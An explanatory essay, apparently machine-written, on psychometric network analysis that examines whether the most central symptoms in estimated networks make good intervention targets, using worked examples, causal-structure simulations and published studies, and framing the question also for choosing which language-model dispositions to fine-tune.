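# Whether Central Nodes in Psychometric Networks Make Good Intervention Targets, and What This Means for Training Dispositions in Language Models

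## Symptom networks and the claim that central symptoms are levers

A psychometric network is a diagram of the statistical relationships among variables that psychologists measure, usually with questionnaires. Each node stands for one variable, such as a symptom, a trait or a habit. Each edge connects two nodes and is weighted by the estimated strength of the link between them. Over roughly the last fifteen years, researchers have drawn these networks for depression, post-traumatic stress, personality, intelligence and attitudes. Many of them then identify the most "central" node, the one with the strongest connections, and suggest that therapists treat it first because a change there should spread to the rest, an idea called the centrality hypothesis.

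The same question arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because their developers choose which dispositions to train. Dispositions are tendencies such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If centrality identified the dispositions whose training also changes the others, developers could compute it from test scores and use it to choose which dispositions to target with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples.

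### Symptoms that cause one another

General medicine often explains several symptoms by one disease. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Borsboom, 2017) gives the example of a patient who coughs up blood, has chest pain and is short of breath. A lung tumour may cause all three symptoms, and if chemotherapy kills the tumour, they fade together. Psychiatry adopted this way of thinking along with the word "symptom", but for nearly all mental disorders, nobody has found a common cause like the tumour. Borsboom's explanation is that no such cause exists and that the symptoms cause one another.

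Many of the proposed links are ordinary. In *Network analysis*, Borsboom and Cramer (2013) give the example of worry causing insomnia, which causes fatigue. Other links form a loop. For example, a person convinced that people can read his mind grows suspicious and avoids company, so he never meets anyone who might correct the belief. On this view, the name of a disorder such as depression refers to a group of symptoms that keep each other going.

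*The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a critical assessment, points out that proponents often defend a causal link between symptoms by saying that it makes sense, and that intuition may be a poor test of causation. Borsboom also has other evidence. Moods that people report several times a day seem to affect one another, and many pairs of symptoms stay correlated after statistical control for all the other symptoms. He rightly calls the correlations indirect evidence, since a common factor (one unmeasured cause behind many symptoms) can produce similar ones.

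Two other parts of the theory matter for treatment. First, the links between symptoms vary in strength. If every symptom affected every other equally, symptoms would differ only in their outside influences, and there would be no reason to prefer one as a target. Second, symptoms in a strongly connected network keep activating each other after the trigger has gone, which is called hysteresis. For example, depression can outlast the loss that set it off. In a weakly connected network, the same loss produces ordinary grief, which passes.

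Borsboom derives three kinds of treatment from the network theory. A clinician can change a symptom directly (suppressing a delusion with medication), remove an outside cause (stopping the drug use that brings on the delusion), or weaken a link between symptoms (teaching the patient in therapy to keep seeing people even when the delusion returns). He thinks successful treatment will generally need to target both symptoms and links. He mentions centrality only in passing, as a possible way to identify which symptoms maintain a disorder. The advice to treat the most central symptom first is therefore an addition to the theory, and it could be wrong even if the theory is right.

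### From questionnaires to a network

Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2016) stress in *Estimating Psychological Networks and their Accuracy* that the edges of a psychometric network are estimates. The connections in a social network or a power grid, by contrast, can be observed directly. Researchers start with a table that has one row per person and one column per questionnaire item. From it they compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pair of items varies together across people.

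A covariance mixes direct and indirect association. Insomnia may go with poor concentration only because both go with fatigue. To separate the two, researchers invert the matrix, and Epskamp and Fried (2016), in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks*, give the formula. Write K for the inverse of Σ and κ<sub>ij</sub> for the entry of K in row i and column j. The partial correlation between items i and j is then

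$$-\frac{\kappa_{ij}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{ii}}\,\sqrt{\kappa_{jj}}}$$

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two items when all the other items are held constant. Regressing each item on all the others and standardising the slopes gives the same number.

To illustrate the inversion with invented figures, suppose that insomnia correlates 0.6 with fatigue, fatigue correlates 0.5 with poor concentration, and insomnia correlates 0.3 with poor concentration. The inverse matrix has −0.94 for insomnia and fatigue, −0.67 for fatigue and poor concentration, and exactly 0 for insomnia and poor concentration. Its diagonal entries are 1.56, 1.90 and 1.33. The formula turns these into partial correlations of 0.54, 0.42 and 0. So the network is a line from insomnia through fatigue to poor concentration, and the correlation of 0.3 between insomnia and poor concentration is the product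 of the two original correlations along that line (0.6 × 0.5).

Real data never give an exact zero, because every sample contains some noise. The number of pairs also grows fast, from 45 with 10 items to 190 with 20 and 1,225 with 50. The usual remedy is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a penalty on the size of the edges. Let S be the covariance matrix of the sample. The software looks for the K that maximises

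$$\log\det(K) - \mathrm{trace}(SK) - \lambda\sum_{i<j}|\kappa_{ij}|$$

The first two terms measure how well K fits the data. The third subtracts more as the entries get larger, so that all edges shrink and the weakest become exactly zero. The number λ sets how harsh the penalty is. In practice the software fits a whole series of networks (100 by default in one common package), from nearly full to empty, and keeps the one with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion:

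$$\mathrm{EBIC} = -2L + E\log(N) + 4\gamma E\log(P)$$

Here L is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit), N the number of people, E the number of edges and P the number of nodes. The researcher sets γ by hand, typically between 0 and 0.5, and a higher value favours fewer edges. The whole procedure is called EBICglasso. When the items have only a few ordered answers ("never", "sometimes", "often"), researchers usually run it on polychoric correlations, which assume that a normally distributed quantity underlies the answers to each item and estimate how strongly those quantities correlate.

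The choice of γ affects how many edges appear in the network. For 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress in 221 people, Epskamp and Fried obtained 105 edges with γ at 0, 95 at 0.25 and 87 at 0.5. They also warn that a missing edge is not evidence that two symptoms are unconnected, since noise in the data may have hidden the link. In *Network analysis*, an overview by many of the field's leading methodologists, Briganti, Scutari and colleagues (2024) say that whether to use the LASSO at all now depends on the dataset and the research question.

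Items with yes/no answers call for a different model, the Ising model, which comes from physics. It assigns a probability to each complete pattern of answers x:

$$\Pr(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \tau_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\omega_{ij}x_i x_j\Big)$$

The parameter τ<sub>i</sub> reflects how readily symptom i occurs by itself, and ω<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of the edge between symptoms i and j. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible symptom pattern, and 20 symptoms have more than a million patterns, so the software usually avoids computing Z by fitting one logistic regression per symptom and combining the results.

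### Measuring how central a node is

Centrality indices come from social network analysis, where researchers used them to identify the most important people. The simplest is strength, the sum of the absolute weights of a node's edges. Expected influence is the same sum with the signs kept, so negative edges lower it.

Closeness and betweenness depend on paths through the network. Researchers usually define the length of an edge as 1 divided by its absolute weight, so strong edges are short. A node's closeness is 1 divided by the sum of its shortest distances to all other nodes. Its betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it.

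Jones, Ma and McNally added more indices in *Bridge Centrality* (2019), for symptoms that connect two disorders. The researcher first sorts the nodes into groups, for instance one per disorder. The software's manual page, R Documentation's *Bridge Centrality*, defines bridge strength as the sum of the absolute weights of the edges from a node to nodes outside its group. Bridge expected influence is the same sum with the signs of the weights kept. Bridge betweenness counts only shortest paths between nodes from different groups, and bridge closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance to the nodes outside its group.

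An invented network of five items has these edges: worry–insomnia 0.30, insomnia–fatigue 0.40, fatigue–low mood 0.25, worry–low mood 0.20, and low mood–seeing friends −0.30. Low mood has three edges, so its strength is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.75. Insomnia has two, so its strength is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. For bridge strength, insomnia and fatigue form one group and the remaining items form the other.

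| Node | Strength | Expected influence | Betweenness | Closeness | Bridge strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| Insomnia | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| Fatigue | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.25 |
| Worry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| Seeing friends | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |

Low mood ranks first on strength, betweenness and closeness, but fourth on expected influence. It drops only because of how one item is worded, since seeing friends is the only item on which a high score is good. If the item had been about avoiding friends, its edge with low mood would be +0.30, and low mood would also rank first on expected influence, at 0.75.

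Published networks have the same quirk. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilayer network analysis of mental health symptoms in UK University students*, estimated a network of eight questionnaire scales from 1,285 students. Depression had an edge of −0.32 to the sleep scale, on which higher scores mean better sleep. Reversing that scale would raise depression's raw expected influence by 0.64, even though the students' sleep would be the same. Depression ranked first on all four of their indices anyway, but when the top symptoms have similar values, the direction of scoring could decide which one a researcher recommends for treatment.

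Closeness and betweenness have lost support. Both measures make sense only if something flows along shortest paths, and *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* concludes that both seem unsuitable for measuring a psychological variable's importance. Some clinical researchers have accepted this. *A Network Approach to the Association Between Emotional Regulation and ADHD Symptoms* still lists closeness and betweenness "for completeness", but warns against using either to guide intervention. Arguments about treatment therefore rely mostly on strength and expected influence.

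### From "most connected" to "treat first"

Spiller, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, are critics of the hypothesis, but they state it clearly. If sleep quality is a central node that affects concentration and irritability, then better sleep should also improve concentration and reduce irritability. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

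1. Symptoms cause one another, and the edges of an estimated network show roughly where and how strongly.
2. A symptom with many strong edges therefore has a large direct effect on many other symptoms.
3. Those symptoms affect their own neighbours, so a change in the central symptom travels further through the network.
4. A therapist can change the central symptom by itself.
5. Treating it first will therefore bring a larger overall improvement than treating another symptom, and may even collapse the feedback that sustains the disorder.

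Bringmann, Albers and colleagues (2021) recall in *Psychopathological networks* that cognitive-behavioural therapists had long held that beliefs, moods and behaviour drive one another. A ranked list of symptoms seemed to offer these therapists a way to choose where to begin. Bringmann and colleagues also write that two nodes are distinct enough to affect each other only if it is possible, at least in theory, to assess each one separately and to intervene on one without intervening on the other. Questionnaire items such as "excited" and "enthusiastic" are near synonyms and probably fail that test.

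Clinical papers still recommend targeting central symptoms. *Network Analysis of Multidimensional Interactions* (2026), a study of patients with advanced cancer, advises that nodes with high expected influence "should be treated as core intervention hubs". Its three top-ranked nodes were functional status, behavioural fatigue and cognitive fatigue. Functional status is an odd intervention hub because it looks more like a summary of how well a patient is doing than something a clinician could change in isolation.

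Other researchers hedge more. *The network structure of daily stress process components*, which compares mothers of children with and without developmental disabilities, suggests that central nodes "may" serve as targets because of possible cascading effects. *Changes in Symptom Networks During Inpatient Cancer Rehabilitation* suggests that treating highly central symptoms may have broader effects on the overall burden, and calls for studies with repeated assessments to test this. In *Using Network Analysis of Adolescent Self-Ratings of ADHD Symptoms*, Gomez and Houghton (2024) report that network experts dispute the hypothesis, but still conclude from the self-ratings of 300 adolescents that treatment planning should prioritize the associations they found.

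Even naming the most central symptom can be difficult. *Symptom interactions of insomnia, anxiety, and depression in early pregnancy* ranks 22 items by strength in a sample of 1,830. An item about feeling slowed down has the highest standardised score, 1.37, but the next three score 1.35, 1.34 and 1.33. After correction for multiple comparisons, the two items differed reliably in strength in only 6 of the 231 possible pairs.

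### Observing a symptom and changing it

Zhang and colleagues, like Gomez and Houghton, analysed surveys that people answered once, without any intervention. With such data, a researcher can compare people who happen to be tired with people who aren't, and find that the tired ones concentrate worse. In an intervention, someone changes fatigue from outside, with a drug or a nap, and then looks at what else changes. Borsboom defines the links of network theory in terms of interventions. Two symptoms are causally connected if an intervention that changed the state of one would change the probability distribution of the other. The centrality hypothesis is also a prediction about interventions, but the number offered in support of it, a sum of partial correlations, comes from observation alone.

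Epskamp and Fried list four ways an edge between items A and B can arise even when researchers have measured every relevant variable: A causes B, B causes A, each causes the other, or both cause a third item in the network. As an example of the last, suppose poor sleep and heavy drinking both cause absence from work but have no effect on each other. Among people with the same amount of absence, those who drink less will tend to sleep worse, so an edge appears between sleep and drinking. An unmeasured cause of both A and B can also produce an edge.

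Another problem is that network theory describes what happens inside one individual over time, while most published networks compare many individuals at a single moment. Spiller and colleagues note that methodologists still disagree about when results from one kind of analysis apply to the other.

The three-item line from earlier links insomnia to fatigue and fatigue to poor concentration. Fatigue is the most central node, with a strength of 0.96 against 0.54 for insomnia and 0.42 for poor concentration. Briganti and colleagues point out that three different causal structures imply the pattern seen here, in which insomnia and poor concentration are independent given fatigue. Insomnia may cause fatigue, which causes poor concentration. The chain may run the other way. Or fatigue may cause both.

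Suppose that the effects are linear and that a treatment lowers one symptom by one standard deviation. If fatigue causes the other two symptoms, treating it lowers insomnia by 0.6 and poor concentration by 0.5, a total of 1.1. Treating insomnia changes neither of the others, so the advice to treat the central symptom is right. If insomnia instead causes fatigue, which in turn causes poor concentration, treating fatigue lowers poor concentration by 0.5 and leaves insomnia unchanged. Treating insomnia lowers fatigue by 0.6 and poor concentration by 0.3, a total of 0.9, so the less central symptom is the better target. The correlations are identical in both cases, so a larger sample would not help to distinguish them. Telling them apart requires additional assumptions or interventions, as Briganti and colleagues put it.

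## What centrality says about causes when the causal structure is known

Nobody knows the true causal structure of real patients' symptoms, so researchers cannot check whether the most central symptom is also the most influential one. They can check this in a system they invent, by choosing the causes, deriving the network those causes would produce, and comparing each node's centrality with the effect of changing it.

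### Three symptoms, four causal structures

Suppose three symptoms, A, B and C, each have a standard deviation of 1. A and B correlate 0.5, B and C correlate 0.5, and A and C correlate 0.25. Inverting the correlation matrix gives partial correlations of 0.45 for A and B, 0.45 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. B has a strength of 0.89 and the other two have 0.45 each, so B is the most central.

Three causal structures fit these correlations exactly, as with insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration earlier. Every coefficient here is 0.5. If A causes B and B causes C, the best target is A, which has a total effect of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on the other two. If the chain runs from C to B to A, the best target is C. B is the best target only in the third structure, where it causes both A and C.

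Ryan, Bringmann and Schuurman explain in *The Challenge of Generating Causal Hypotheses Using Network Models* (2022) that we cannot tell from the network which of these structures is the true one. B is still a sensible target, because someone who thought the three structures equally likely would expect a total effect of 0.67 from changing B and 0.25 from changing either A or C.

The bet fails if B is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Suppose that A and C are unrelated and each causes B with a coefficient of 0.5. A and C now correlate 0, but each still correlates 0.5 with B. The partial correlations are 0.58 for A and B, 0.58 for B and C, and −0.33 for A and C. The edge between A and C is false, since neither symptom affects the other. It appears for the same reason as the earlier edge between sleep and drinking.

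B is again the most central node, and this time changing it moves nothing.

| Causal structure | Strength of A / B / C | Total effect of changing A | Total effect of changing B | Total effect of changing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A ← B ← C | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A ← B → C | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.45 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A → B ← C | 0.91 / 1.15 / 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

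*What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* uses a three-node case of this kind to warn clinicians that the central symptom may be the end point of a causal chain. In the data, A and C are uncorrelated until B is held constant, a pattern that only the collider produces among the four structures. Ranking the nodes by strength discards this information, because strength counts the false edge between A and C like any other. Expected influence is even more misleading because it subtracts that edge from the scores of A and C, which lowers them to 0.24 and leaves B further ahead.

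### Random causal graphs

A three-variable example can't show how common the problem is, so *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* (Dablander and Hinne, 2019) used thousands of computer-generated causal structures. All were directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop.

The graphs had between 10 and 50 nodes, ranged from sparse to dense, and came in four common shapes, including one in which a few nodes had most of the connections. Each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dablander and Hinne generated 5,000 observations from each graph and estimated an undirected network with the LASSO, much as a clinical researcher would. They then computed degree (the number of edges), strength, closeness,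 betweenness and eigenvector centrality, which gives a node a high score when its neighbours have high scores. They ran every combination of settings 500 times.

They measured true causal influence in two ways. The first starts from the average causal effect, the expected change in Y when someone sets Z one unit higher:

$$ACE(Z \to Y) = E[Y \mid do(Z = z+1)] - E[Y \mid do(Z = z)]$$

The term *do* marks a value that someone sets from outside. On the first measure, a node's score is the sum of its absolute effects on its "children", the variables it causes directly. The second measure is how far the joint distribution of the variables departs from the original when all the arrows leaving the node are cut (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The published correlations use the second measure, and the first gave the same results.

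The rank correlation between centrality and causal influence averaged between 0.3 and 0.5, but for individual graphs it mostly ranged from −0.1 to 0.7. In graphs of 30 nodes or more, it fell as the graphs became denser and eventually turned negative. Dablander and Hinne also checked how often the most central node was the most influential. For most settings, they could not distinguish this rate from that of picking a node at random.

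They explain that an undirected network does not distinguish a node with many effects from a node with many causes. In a dense graph, the nodes at the end of the causal order have many causes, so they have many edges and high centrality even though they influence little or nothing. The false edges between causes of a shared effect distort the scores further.

Eigenvector centrality did much better, and its correlation with causal influence even rose with density. The steep rise disappeared, however, when Dablander and Hinne drew the weights from a distribution with a mean of 0. They think a mean of 0.3 is more realistic, but say they have no strong conviction about this.

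The study's samples of 5,000 are larger than most clinical ones, so small samples can't explain the poor results. But neither causal measure fully captures the total causal effect that matters for treatment, because both leave out effects beyond a node's children. In the chain from A through B to C, A and B would tie on both measures, even though changing A has a larger total effect. Counting effects further down the chain would favour the early nodes, so it would probably have made centrality look worse. In graphs of 10 to 25 nodes, the size of most symptom networks, centrality seems to carry some information about the causal ranking but to be a poor way to pick the single best target.

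### Symptoms that feed back on each other

Supporters of the network approach can reply that, in their theory, symptoms keep each other going in loops, which acyclic graphs exclude by definition. Park, Waldorp and Ryan (2024), in *Discovering cyclic causal models in psychological research*, agree that acyclic models are probably unsuitable for many mental disorders, and they test methods that allow for cycles. If most links run both ways, a node's edges might be a decent guide to its effects.

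Dablander and Hinne anticipated this, and answer that a loop may appear only because measurements are too far apart in time. Tonight's insomnia causes tomorrow's fatigue, which causes tomorrow night's insomnia, but nothing affects its own past. If measured often enough, such a system has no cycles. Another option is to assume that the system has settled into an equilibrium and model that. In *Equilibrium Causal Models*, Ryan and Dablander (2025) work out when this approach lets researchers learn about processes within a person from data collected at one moment.

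These answers save the acyclic framework, but they don't settle whether centrality identifies good targets when causes form loops. Suppose that A and B affect each other with a coefficient of 0.3 in both directions, that B and C do the same, and that outside influences on the three are independent and equally variable. If a therapist raises B by one unit and holds it there, A and C each rise by 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Doing the same to A raises B by 0.33 and C by 0.10, for a total of 0.43. B is therefore the best target, and it is also the most central node, with a strength of 1.06.

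Now suppose the loops are lopsided, so that A and C each affect B with a coefficient of 0.5, but B affects each of them with a coefficient of only 0.1. B's strength is again 1.06, and B is still the most central node. But raising B now changes A and C by a total of only 0.2, while raising A changes B and C by a total of 0.58. So the reply works when the two directions of each loop are about equally strong. A researcher can't tell whether they are from an undirected edge, because it is a single number for both directions.

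Centrality can fail to identify the most influential nodes even when loops are balanced. Van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2021), in *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features*, simulated a version of the Ising model in which nodes switch between two states over time. Centrality should do well in this model because every connection works equally in both directions and is known exactly. They used 16 random networks of 10 nodes each, plus a network of depressive symptoms estimated from 241 people who had lost a partner and 274 who were still married.

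In each run they pushed one node towards a particular state for a while, then stopped. Until the system returned to normal, they added up how much the probabilities of all nodes' states differed from those in an undisturbed system. The node whose push produced the largest total difference was the "driver". They compared the drivers with the nodes that ranked highest on degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, at three levels of random noise.

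The centrality indices often identified the driver under "hard" interventions, which fix a node in one state regardless of its neighbours, but mostly failed under "soft" interventions, which only make one state more likely. This is because a highly connected node has many neighbours holding it in the majority state, so a soft intervention hardly changes it. In the symptom network at medium noise, the driver was feeling sad under soft interventions and feeling disliked by others under hard ones. Only betweenness identified feeling disliked, and no index identified both drivers, because an index gives one ranking per network regardless of the intervention's strength.

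The soft push had the same strength for every node, which complicates the comparison because the same push changes a weakly connected node more than a hub. Van Elteren and colleagues grant that hubs might have larger effects if every node were changed by the same amount. The right comparison depends on what a clinician wants to know. Equal pushes seem the better model for deciding which symptom to target with a fixed number of therapy sessions, and psychotherapy probably resembles a soft push more than a hard one. The simulations also record only that the other symptoms changed, not whether they got better or worse.

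Researchers who follow the same person over time can predict each symptom from all symptoms at the previous measurement, which lets them estimate arrows that run forward in time instead of undirected edges. But the centrality ranking then depends on how often they measure. Ryan and Hamaker (2021), in *Time to Intervene*, show this with an invented system of stress, anxiety, self-consciousness and physical discomfort that changes continuously, computing expected influence from outgoing arrows only. With hourly measurements, physical discomfort ranked first at 0.557 and anxiety last at −0.109. With half-hourly measurements of the same system, anxiety ranked first at 0.038 and physical discomfort fell to −0.002.

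The two networks disagree because an hourly arrow combines all the effects one variable has on another within the hour, including those that pass through other variables. Ryan and Hamaker propose estimating the moment-to-moment effects and calculating centrality from those. The researcher must also specify the type of intervention. A "pulse" changes a variable briefly, such as by showing someone an unpleasant photograph, while a "press" holds it at a new level for some time. This kind of centrality would be informative about treatment, but only because it is computed from a causal model. It is valid only if the model is correct, no outside variable confounds the effects, and a therapist can change one variable without altering the rest of the system.

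### Assumptions borrowed from social networks

The standard centrality indices aren't reliable even when the causal structure is known. In public health, experts often draw causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show what they believe causes what, including feedback. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that used centrality to pick intervention targets from such diagrams, 22 of them published since 2021.

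To test the practice, they took one diagram about body weight and social norms and drew four alternative versions that described the same system and were as defensible as the original. One added intermediate steps such as energy intake, another merged two similar loops, and another dropped a variable that was just the difference between two others. The betweenness rankings changed across the versions, whether or not the calculation took the direction of the arrows into account. The group's norm about weight ranked above individual body mass index in the original, but below it once the intermediate steps were added. The first ranking suggests a community campaign, and the second suggests helping individuals change their diet.

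Closeness was more stable when it followed the arrows. Among the factors that all five versions shared, the same one ranked first in four of them, though Crielaard and colleagues suspect this is a coincidence. They didn't test strength, the index that clinical papers now use most, so their results provide little evidence about it. But one problem they identify also applies to strength: a factor can improve one outcome and worsen another, and its importance score will count both effects as influence.

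The instability of betweenness is easier to understand given that the indices come from social network analysis. *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* explains that each index fits a particular kind of traffic between people. Closeness and betweenness suit a parcel, which travels from sender to recipient by the most efficient route. A simple count or sum of connections suits an email warning, which goes to all of a person's contacts at once. Gossip spreads from one person to the next, and none of the usual indices suits it, according to the classification the paper adopts.

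It is unclear which of these, if any, resembles what happens between symptoms. According to the paper, the email pattern, which would favour strength, is somewhat more plausible than gossip, but it is doubtful that anything flows between symptoms at all. Adding or removing a variable can also drastically change rankings that depend on shortest paths.

The indices also treat nodes as interchangeable except for their connections. This may be reasonable for children in a playground network, but symptoms differ in severity. Suicidal thoughts are more serious than a loss of interest in sex, regardless of their edges. A clinician who followed the ranking strictly could treat the less dangerous symptom first.

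Centrality can mislead even in social networks, which it was designed to analyze. The same paper recounts a study of criminals in the cannabis trade, where targeting the most central people did not disrupt the network and sometimes strengthened it. Their many contacts had made them visible and easy to trace, so high centrality was a sign of vulnerability more than of power.

The objection about shortest paths does not apply to strength. Exchangeability is a problem for strength, but a clinician could deal with it by weighing severity separately. The harder problem, as the three-variable example showed, is that adding up undirected edges mixes a symptom's effects with its causes.

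Several alternatives to centrality try to estimate effects more directly. *What do centrality measures measure in psychological networks?* points to impulse response functions, which economists use to calculate how a shock to one variable affects the others over time. *GGMNIRA as a Gaussian Graphical Model Extension of the NodeIdentifyR Algorithm* (2026) simulates changes to nodes in a fitted network model and computes how the other nodes respond. All such methods still depend on a model estimated from observations, so any causal errors in that model carry over into their results.

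Experiments can supply the missing direction. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) recommends a method from biology that combines observations of an undisturbed system with data from experiments on its variables. The experiments show which variables respond when another one changes. A second step then removes arrows that an indirect route could explain, though it does not always recover the right direct causes. This is a smaller problem for choosing a target, because an experiment that changes one variable and measures all the others gives that variable's total effect even if the route is unknown.

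## How common causes, overlapping items and small samples make nodes look central

Dablander and Hinne simulated variables that affected one another, and they had large samples with error-free values for every variable. Clinical questionnaire data fall well short of these conditions, so an item can rank as the most central for several reasons without affecting any other item.

### One cause behind all the items

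Three symptoms, A, B and C, could have no effect on one another and still correlate because a common factor causes all three, as the lung tumour did in the earlier example. Psychologists call the strength of the factor's link to each symptom a loading. The correlation between any two symptoms is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C give correlations of 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C.

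The partial correlations are 0.44 between A and B, 0.24 between A and C, and 0.10 between B and C. None is zero, because holding the third symptom constant does not hold the condition constant. A has a strength of 0.68, B has 0.54 and C has 0.34, which is the order of the loadings. Only a change in the condition changes all three symptoms. Changing A has no effect on B or C, just as a cough suppressant does not relieve chest pain, even though the usual advice would be for a therapist to start with A.

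The match between strength and loadings is no accident of these figures. For a single factor, with λ<sub>i</sub> as the loading of item i, inverting the correlation matrix gives the partial correlation between items i and j as

$$\rho_{ij} = g_i\,g_j,\qquad g_i=\sqrt{\frac{u_i}{1+\sum_k u_k-u_i}},\qquad u_i=\frac{\lambda_i^2}{1-\lambda_i^2}$$

A higher loading always means a higher g. The difference in strength between items i and j is (g<sub>i</sub> − g<sub>j</sub>) multiplied by the sum of g over the remaining items. So with three or more items and positive loadings, the item with the higher loading always has the higher strength.

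In *Problems with Centrality Measures in Psychopathology Symptom Networks*, Hallquist, Wright and Molenaar (2021) showed that this also holds in estimated networks. They generated data from factor models, estimated networks with the EBICglasso, and compared each item's centrality with its loading in a factor analysis. Strength correlated 0.97 to 0.98 with the loadings, whether the data came from one factor or several. With one factor, closeness correlated 0.94 and betweenness 0.74. With several factors, the correlations for both fell to between 0.31 and 0.55.

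In two further simulations, some items had more than one source. In the first, two items that belonged to different factors also shared a small factor of their own. The edge between them tracked this extra tie almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997), but the tie also raised their overall strength. In the second, 16 items each loaded 0.80 on one of two factors, while a seventeenth loaded on both, at values from 0.20 to 0.80. The strength of the seventeenth item depended about equally on its two loadings. A clinician therefore can't tell from a high strength value whether an item reflects one condition strongly or two conditions moderately.

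An item of this kind can even be the most central in the network. Suppose that three anxiety symptoms each load 0.7 on one factor, three depression symptoms each load 0.7 on a second, unrelated factor, and poor concentration loads 0.5 on both. Poor concentration is the weakest indicator of either condition, yet its strength is 1.08, against 0.85 for each of the other six symptoms. If a researcher groups it with the anxiety symptoms, it also has the highest bridge strength, at 0.54, with no other symptom above 0.28. It looks like the symptom through which anxiety spreads to depression, but treating it would change none of the others.

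The common factor can be an illness, but it can also be a tendency to agree with most statements or to describe everything in one's life as worse than others would. Language models' questionnaire answers have a common component too. Whatever the factor is, the item with the highest loading is a good choice for a short screening test because it provides more information about the factor than any other single item. Strength centrality is therefore useful for choosing screening items, which is a different task from choosing what to treat.

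### Overlapping items and missing ones

Two items with nearly the same meaning will have a strong edge between them, and that edge counts towards the strength of both. In a network of four items that all correlate 0.3, every item has a strength of 0.56. Suppose we add a near copy of the first item, which correlates 0.8 with the original and 0.3 with the other three. The original's strength rises to 0.97, while the other three drop to 0.50. The edge between the two copies accounts for 0.76 of that 0.97. The original now looks more central, even though its edges to the other three items have fallen from a total of 0.56 to 0.21.

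The way psychologists build questionnaires makes such overlap likely. As van Bork, Lunansky and Borsboom (2024) describe in *Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology*, test makers usually fit a statistical model, often a factor model, and rewrite or remove the items that don't fit it. If they judge the test by Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, they need either many items or strongly correlated items for a high score. These criteria make sense for measuring a single underlying quantity, but a researcher who later builds a network from the same questionnaire uses items selected for having a lot in common.

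Researchers can merge near duplicates before estimating the network, but deciding which variables belong in it is harder. Neal and Neal (2023) call this the boundary specification problem in *Out of Bounds?*. A node's centrality depends on which other nodes the researcher includes, so a different selection can change the ranking. In the anxiety and depression example, if the questionnaire had left out three depression questions, the network would have contained only the three anxiety symptoms and poor concentration. Poor concentration would then have fallen from first place to last, with a strength of 0.48 against 0.75 for each of the others.

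In *Network psychometrics in practice*, a guide for researchers using these networks, Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that centrality can change with the selection of variables and that researchers cannot generalise it from one network to another. This is a serious concession because treatment advice has to generalise. A therapist who targets poor concentration is treating a patient whose symptoms are not limited to those on one questionnaire.

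Leaving out a variable can also create edges. In the earlier line from insomnia through fatigue to poor concentration, the first and last items had no edge between them, but they would have one of 0.30 if the question about fatigue were left out. *The effects of omitted variables and measurement error* points out that most network models do not account for omitted variables and rarely allow for error in the answers.

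Measuring a symptom with error is like partly omitting it from the network. Suppose that 30% of the variation in the fatigue answers is noise. Controlling for those answers no longer removes all of fatigue's influence, so a false edge of 0.11 appears between insomnia and poor concentration. Fatigue's strength falls from 0.96 to 0.76. It still ranks first here, but if the symptoms were closer in strength, a badly worded question could lower a symptom's rank.

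### Luck in small samples

Even if every item were distinct and well chosen, some node would have the highest estimated strength by chance. In *new paper on stability and accuracy of psychological networks*, Fried demonstrates this with a simulated network of eight variables in which all edges are equally strong, so no node is more central than another. In a sample of 500 people drawn from that network, the edge between B and C appeared strongest and B appeared most central. A researcher with only the sample would have reported both as findings. The problem gets worse with fewer people or more variables.

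Researchers use the bootstrap to check how much an estimated network depends on which people happened to be sampled. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, then estimates the network again. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If an edge's weight varies widely across the repetitions, the original estimate of it is imprecise. The same procedure can test whether two nodes differ in strength by more than chance would produce.

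Researchers measure the stability of the whole centrality ranking with the correlation-stability (CS) coefficient. The software drops a random share of the participants, re-estimates the network from the rest, and correlates the new centrality values with the original ones. The coefficient is the largest share it can drop while keeping that correlation at 0.7 or higher in 95% of the repetitions. The usual guideline is that CS should be at least 0.25 and preferably above 0.5.

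A good CS coefficient does not guarantee that the top symptom is the right one. The first few nodes can change order even when the correlation is 0.7, and CS measures only how stable the ranking is within one set of answers. Höller, Schreiber and colleagues (2022), in *The Mereology of Depression*, estimated networks of 21 depressive symptoms for 401 outpatients before, during and after cognitive behavioural therapy. The coefficients were 0.59, 0.67 and 0.59, all above the preferred level. Worthlessness was the most central symptom before therapy and after 12 sessions, but loss of energy was the most central at the end. The ranking was not arbitrary, since loss of interest in sex came last all three times. The therapy may have caused the change at the top, but we cannot tell without a control group.

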